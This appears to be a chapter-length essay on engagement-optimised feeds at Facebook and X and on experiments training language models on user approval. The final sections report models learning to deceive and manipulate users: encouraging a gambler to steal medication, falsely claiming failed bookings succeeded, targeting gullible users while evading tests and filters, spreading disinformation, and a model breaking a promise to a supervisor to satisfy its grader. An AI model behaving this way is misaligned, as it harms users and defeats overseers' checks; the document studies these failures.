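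Some designs try to keep users' tastes from changing. Dean and Morgenstern show that a suitable random mixture of items can keep a user's preferences nearly constant in their model if the available content is varied enough. *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) keeps separate records of a user's lasting preferences, passing interests and mere exposure, so that the recommender does not count repeated exposure to an item as evidence that the user likes it. In simulations this raised long-term value by 6% to 8% over the best alternative, which suggests that protecting users from feedback loops does not always have to reduce a platform's score.

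Every penalty of this kind requires someone to judge how much change is acceptable. Many people who discover jazz through a music service would be glad their tastes had changed, but a penalty based on their original tastes would count the change against the recommender. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the size of any single preference shift and the total over time, relative to how the person's preferences would have developed under a reference system. The appropriate reference system depends on the person's culture and stage of development, so a designer cannot determine it from the data.

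## Facebook and X: what engagement-ranked feeds did to publishers and readers

An optimiser can influence the people who produce content as well as those who see it. Publishers, politicians and activists can see how many people each of their posts reaches on a social network, which gives them a reason to make more of whatever reaches the most. Facebook's staff documented this effect after the company changed its ranking in 2018. Researchers have also run large experiments on readers of Facebook and X (called Twitter until July 2023) that test parts of the process in Russell's argument.

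### The points behind Facebook's 2018 ranking

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised stream of posts where people on Facebook spend most of their time there. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would predict which posts people were likely to discuss with their friends and place them higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

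Facebook also had a commercial reason for adopting the new measure, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the service, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). That Wall Street Journal article and a CNN report by Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, both drew on internal documents and give the point values behind the measure.

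| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. The two reports differ on event invitations. Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" RSVP.

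Suppose one post gets 200 likes and 2 long comments, and another gets 40 likes and 20 long comments. The first scores 200 + 2 × 30 = 260 points and the second scores 40 + 20 × 30 = 640. The second post ranks higher although far fewer people liked it. Its score would be the same whether the 20 comments were condolences or insults.

Facebook then adjusted the total for how well the people involved knew each other, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If all the interactions on the first post were between friends and all those on the second were between strangers, the first would keep its score of 260 and the second would fall to 192. The multipliers favoured conversations among friends, but a post that started a big enough argument among strangers could still score very well.

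The company based the weights partly on surveys that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that this research looked quite limited. The internal note on the surveys did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

### What publishers and parties did

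In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading best. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments were long enough to count and came from strangers, they were worth 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes from friends. Peretti said that BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

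BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in getting the ranking changed, but Facebook's own researchers found a similar pattern. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on those links were more negative. The researcher predicted that some publishers would exploit this at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

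Political parties described making the same adjustment. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. The team blamed the change in ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

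These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for a nasty campaign. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, and those clashes could have caused much of the rise. Nobody compared parties that faced the new ranking with similar parties that did not. The stronger evidence is that publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, though they had little else in common.

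Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in American society had been growing long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. Another spokesperson told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", since the ranking already took account of likes, comments and shares. Stone's point is a good answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded parties for attacking each other.

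Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the software expected to collect comments and shares as people reshared them. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content on civic and health topics, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, recorded Zuckerberg's view that the company would not go further "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the new measure. By then, Facebook would broadly adopt a change that made the feed less hostile only if it barely lowered the MSI score.

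Facebook reduced some of the weights. It had already cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in 2020 it decided to lower it to zero. Staff had first discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

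### Why withheld reach works as a penalty

A feed has limited space, so moving one post up pushes others down. In the 2018 announcement, Mosseri warned publishers that organisations whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. Facebook was not fining anybody or deleting their posts, but losing reach has much the same effect as a fine for an organisation that has built its audience on the feed.

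The more a publisher relies on a feed, the more it loses when the feed sends it fewer readers. Suppose two news sites each lose half of their visitors from Facebook. If the first got 60% of its visitors from Facebook and the second got 10%, the first loses 30% of its whole audience and the second loses 5%. The first site has to work out which posts Facebook ranks highly, while the second can carry on as before.

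Compared with the previous six months, traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, which was known for local forums. Tolles, the former chief executive of Topix, said Facebook had been its main source of traffic. Breitbart's fall suggests that provocative material did not guarantee success, though Facebook was also reducing the reach of publishers in general. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, had the opposite complaint to Peretti's. He said the talk of a healthier platform was a pretext for showing people fewer conservative videos.

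As defined earlier, offering extra reach is trading, while threatening to take reach away is closer to coercion. Which term fits the 2018 change depends on the starting point. A publisher that compares its reach with what it had in 2017 sees Facebook attaching a condition to something the publisher already had. Facebook could reply that it never owed anyone an audience and that publishers remained free to find readers elsewhere. But that freedom is of little use to a party in the middle of an election campaign when its voters and rivals are all on Facebook.

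Either way, the ranking had power over these organisations without having authority. Facebook's software favoured attacks, but that did not persuade the Spanish parties that attacks were a good idea. They told the company that they felt trapped, and carried on with the attacks.

The ranking could have changed the feed even if no one had adapted to it, by giving more reach to publishers who already produced divisive material and less to others. The internal documents don't separate this effect from deliberate adaptation.

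### Emotional contagion on Facebook

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users to see whether this would affect what they wrote themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. In one, the software left out some posts that contained a positive word, and in the other, some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Nearly half of all posts contained a positive word and fewer than a quarter contained a negative one, so each experiment had its own control group, in which the software left out a matching share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people posted.

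| | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in feed | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts in feed | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People's moods, as far as their words reveal them, moved in the same direction as their feeds, but the effects were tiny. The largest was one fewer positive word in every thousand. Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between groups relative to the usual spread between people, was at most 0.02, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. An experiment needs hundreds of thousands of people to detect an effect this size.

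Word counts are also an indirect measure of feelings, since people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation can't explain all the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But those crossover effects were among the smallest in the experiment.

People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote only 0.3% fewer. Removing emotional posts, especially positive ones, made people less active in this experiment, so a feed ranked to maximise activity would tend to keep them.

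The users did not know they were in an experiment. For consent, Kramer and colleagues relied on the data policy that everyone accepts on joining Facebook. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

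### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The emotional contagion study changed which posts people saw but left the ranking in place. To find out what the ranking itself does, researchers usually compare it with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, compared the standard Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US presidential election. The study was a partnership between university researchers and Meta, which owns both platforms. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). From late September to late December, the researchers gave a random part of each group a chronological feed and left the others with the standard one.

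People in the chronological-feed group spent about a fifth less time per day on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. The ranked group spent 73% more time than the average US user and the chronological group 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*. A Facebook employee had already written, in an internal document that Gizmodo published, that use and engagement fall immediately wherever the company turns ranking off.

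Facebook's chronological feed also changed what users saw. It contained 43% less uncivil material, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, which rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. The share of posts from people and pages that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

After three months, the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. They had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation. Two related experiments on Facebook also had no measurable effect on political attitudes. One removed all reshared posts, and the other cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. People who saw no reshares did know less about the news.

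Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, offered several possible reasons: three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people also get information elsewhere. Another possible reason, reported by Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, is that the friends of people with a chronological feed still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends passed on. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023).

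Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the study's control group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that during the experiment, around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group's "standard" feed therefore had unusual safeguards for part of the study, which Guess and colleagues had not reported.

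In a separate set of Facebook data on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. In the experiment, the chronological feed's untrustworthy share was 69% higher than the ranked feed's. Without the emergency measures, it would have been roughly 28% higher (1.69 × 0.76 ≈ 1.28). This estimate assumes that the measures caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, neither of which is certain. Bagchi and colleagues add that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

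Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the finding about attitudes. The experiment showed that replacing Facebook's late-2020 ranking with a chronological feed made no detectable difference to polarisation. That ranking included emergency measures, so the experiment didn't test whether replacing the ordinary ranking would have had the same result. Facebook later withdrew the measures, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

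### What X's ranking amplified and what users wanted

The Meta experiments measured people's attitudes weeks or months after the change. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) instead asked people about individual tweets. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and answered questions about each one.

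Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores vary. A shift of 0.24 SD would move a score from the middle of a typical distribution to about the 59th percentile.

| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
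| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the question of influence. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. In politics, the ranking therefore held people's attention with material they said they did not want. This is better evidence than the BBC headline experiment that what readers can't resist differs from what they want, because the researchers asked readers what they wanted.

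Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person rated most highly. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed, largely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Giving people what they say they want would make feeds more pleasant, but possibly more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome.

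This study recorded how people felt immediately after each tweet, so it does not show whether those feelings accumulate over weeks of ordinary use. It also did not alter anyone's feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Turning hostility up and down

Affective polarisation is hostility towards people of the opposing party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) suspected that it depends on how much hostile material people see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they tested this by varying the amount of such material in people's X feeds, without X's help.

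The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X and installed a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. When they opened their feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which scored political posts on eight features, including partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and support for violence. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, reports that such posts made up about 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

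The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treated group's feeds for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number the treated group saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

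Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, people who had seen less hostility rated their opponents 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with long-term trends in the United States, where feelings have taken about three years to cool by the same amount. Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller than that comparison suggests, and the researchers did not test whether they lasted.

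Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 when the researchers asked about them within the feed. These effects had probably faded by the time of a survey after the experiment, which found no significant difference in emotions. About 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also shows that a feed can change someone's attitude a little without their noticing, which is hard to describe as deference.

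In the experiment, removing or adding hostile posts made no significant difference to how long people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. Hostile political posts also attracted no more engagement than other political posts. The experiment therefore does not show that maximising engagement produces hostility. But political posts in general did better than non-political ones, so an engagement-based ranking might spread hostility simply by favouring politics. The lack of a significant difference is encouraging for companies, since it suggests that a less hostile feed might have little effect on engagement, but a larger study could still find a small loss.

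### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's ranking as the company had built it. In 2023 users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

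Before the experiment, about a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed and the rest used the ranked one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and of switching it off for the second, whereas earlier studies had only switched it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. Among users who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The change appeared mainly among Republicans and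 independents. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in several hundred participants' feeds under both settings. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Ranking also raised the share of posts from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Like publishers on Facebook, news organisations on X thus depended for much of their reach on a ranking that favoured others.

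The ranked feed also introduced people to accounts they did not follow. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they went back to the chronological feed. The researchers found that if these participants had gone back, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

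This is a plausible reason why switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect, but the experiment did not demonstrate it directly. The researchers inferred persistence from two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see.

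The experiment also doesn't show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system that maximises engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment. An earlier study found that the ranking already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, so Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation.

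Of the cases so far, this one has the clearest evidence that a deployed ranking system changed what people believed. It did so by exposing them to persuasive activists, whom they then chose to follow. If anyone gained authority over these users, it was more likely the activists than the algorithm, but the study did not measure whether users accepted the activists' claims on trust.

### How null and positive results can both hold

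The experiments appear to contradict each other, but they tested different changes and measured different things.

| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: ranked to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Milli and colleagues | None; users rated tweets from both feeds | One sitting | Colder towards opponents just after reading |
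| Piccardi and colleagues | X: hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards opponents |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | More conservative on current issues; no change in hostility |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |

The Meta study and the second half of the X study tested nearly the same change, taking a ranked feed away from long-standing users, and had the same result. The positive result came from people who were new to the ranked feed, or had at least been avoiding it. By 2020 hardly any Facebook users would have fitted that description, so the Meta study could not have detected the effect of first exposure.

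The results may also differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Both studies found no change in hostility between the parties, an attitude people may have held for decades. An opinion about a recent criminal investigation is easier to change. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, but they removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone. A chronological feed changes everything at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these opposing effects could have cancelled out.

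The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. It made up about 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5.3% of Instagram feeds in the 2020 study, but about half of what people saw in the X study. The studies defined political content differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. X's ranking therefore had far more political material to reorder.

Timing explains some of the remaining differences. Milli and colleagues measured users' reactions within moments of their reading a tweet, when one would expect the reactions to be strongest. Piccardi and colleagues found a clear effect on anger inside the feed but could not detect one in the survey afterwards. Short-term changes like these are compatible with no change after three months.

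All these experiments also share a limitation, which Milli and colleagues discuss. Each changed or compared feeds only for its own participants, while the platform went on ranking posts for everyone else, so publishers and parties had no reason to write differently. If a Polish party has made 80% of its posts negative to rank higher, a supporter who switches to a chronological feed still gets mostly negative posts from the party. Because that negativity is present in both feeds, comparing them would not measure any effect the ranking had on readers by changing what the party wrote.

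## Experiments that train language models to win approval

On Facebook, publishers and political parties had to work out what the ranking favoured and then write more of it. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' approval makes that adjustment automatically. Since 2024, researchers have trained models this way, mostly with simulated users, and examined what the models learned to say.

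### How ratings become training

Chat models usually learn from paid annotators, who judge replies by written guidelines. Users' ratings cost nothing, arrive in large numbers and reflect what users like. To train on them, a company collects conversations with their ratings and adjusts the model to write more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. It then releases the new version and repeats the process.

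The training procedure receives only the reply and its rating. A user may give a thumbs-up because the advice was sound, because it was flattering, or because it contained a lie the user has not yet discovered. All three ratings count the same, so training reinforces flattery and undiscovered lies as well as sound advice.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a Llama 3 model for its chatbot, Meta AI, to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Meta chose hearts partly because they predict return visits. When the share of hearts in a new user's feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the engineers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies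 would get one. They then trained the chatbot on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts at once.

In a live test, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than a version with no weight on them, and a version with a larger weight received 28% more. The starting rate was 0.1%, so a 28% rise means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. When the engineers trained the model too heavily for hearts, it kept ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, which users seldom reward.

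### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) were the first to show, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training language models to win approval can produce much worse behaviour than a bubbly tone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users in about 128,000 invented situations of four kinds.

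| Task | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | Hearing that all is well | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as a first cigarette | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
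| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

After each conversation, the simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method designed for single good or bad labels instead of comparisons between two replies. The new model then held the next round of conversations.

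Selection can quickly amplify a rare behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model lies about the failed booking in 8 of 160 conversations, and those 8 get the highest ratings. Keeping only the top-rated sixteenth, or ten conversations, as examples for the model to imitate raises the share that contain the lie from 5% to 80%.

Before training, the model caused few problems, apart from some bad advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing.

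The model learned this behaviour in conversations of only one or two turns. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten, the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The click-maximiser in Russell's argument has to change what its users want, whereas this model mostly had to learn what they would already reward. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, lasting changes in the user.

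### Learning whom to target

Many people who seek help with an addiction would give a bad rating to a therapist who encouraged it, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy task again with two kinds of user. Some users, described in the chatbot's notes as gullible or overdependent on it, rewarded encouragement. The rest, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

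The researchers also tested a model trained with a group of users of whom 10% were susceptible. They gave it two versions of a case about a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier. According to the notes in one version, he tended to treat the therapist's words as absolute truth, and the model told him to take a small dose to get through the week. According to the notes in the other, he was willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, and the model praised him for staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

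The researchers wrote the man in the first version as someone who already deferred to the chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can teach a model to exploit authority it already has, by picking out the people who will accept bad advice and reward it. It doesn't show a model gaining authority over anyone.

Deference was not the only usable sign. In follow-up tests, half the users were susceptible and the researchers changed the clues:

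- When susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use favourite colour, and did so faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility.
- When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to judge users by how they answered. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

The second result includes many mistakes, so a model that targets people imperfectly will also harm some who would not have rewarded it.

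### Why average-case tests miss it

If 2% of users are susceptible, and a model harms all of them and nobody else, it behaves well in 98% of conversations. A tester who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A tester who uses standard questions is even more likely to miss the harm, because those questions may contain none of the signs that set off the behaviour.

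Williams and colleagues tested their models with two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Language models acting as judges were better at recognising overt harm in the therapy and political tasks, but only when they saw conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester would not normally have.

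Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy model to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often also wrote about misleading the user for that purpose. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

### Filters and extra safety data

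As a remedy, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into the training. This made little difference to the therapy model, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best on every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the trained model from claiming that it had bought the ticket. The trained model instead learned to avoid bad ratings by nudging users to doubt the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to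 the failed bookings and the researchers had told it that hiding an error counts as deception.

The therapy filter failed for a different reason. Most of the conversations it let through were borderline or harmless, but a model trained on them still became harmful. Removing the worst examples was not enough because the remaining ones still encouraged the same kind of behaviour.

A developer can also change how the model is scored. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a listener's beliefs were from the truth after each turn of a conversation, for example when a model playing a seller described a house to a buyer. Models given standard training on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%. Training that penalised deception over the whole conversation reduced deception by 77.6%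 compared with other instruction-trained models. The method needs a record of the truth, which the researchers had because they invented the houses. A company has such a record when a booking fails, but seldom when a user asks for advice about their marriage.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Sellers and politicians also want approval, and they compete for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models had to base each text on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and were instructed to be truthful. An audience of 20 simulated people read two versions of each text and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought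 of each version.

GPT-4o checked each text against its source to measure harm. The table shows the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Share of texts with harmful content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
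| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; harmful encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the harms rose along with success. Some of the fabrications were small, such as giving a bombing's death toll as 80 when the reported figure was 78. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts changed the most, nearly tripling from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Harmful encouragement from the same model rose by only about three posts, and GPT-4o agreed least well with human judges in this category.

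The results support a weaker conclusion than the "bargain" in the paper's title, in which a model gives up honesty for success. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches were barely more successful (a win rate of 50.1%) but misrepresented products more often. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

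El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose again, election disinformation did not change, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Neither audience could look anything up, so a false claim could reduce the model's approval only if it sounded false. Real readers can check claims, which El and Zou acknowledge might reduce the effect.

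### Siding with the grader

In the therapy experiment the user also supplied the score, so the model could please the user and score well at the same time. In commercial training the score often comes from software called a grader, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. A model might learn to do what its users want or what the grader rewards. Its ordinary behaviour won't show which it has learned as long as both lead to the same behaviour.

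In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos saying that the grader wanted one thing and that users or OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies do what the grader supposedly wants, the model favours the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders.

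In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

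In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leaders the opposite preference, so the late version mostly broke its promise when it had learned that the leaders wanted honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tests that compared harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's preferences also gained influence during training. The relative influence of users and leaders changed little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply learned the documents better.

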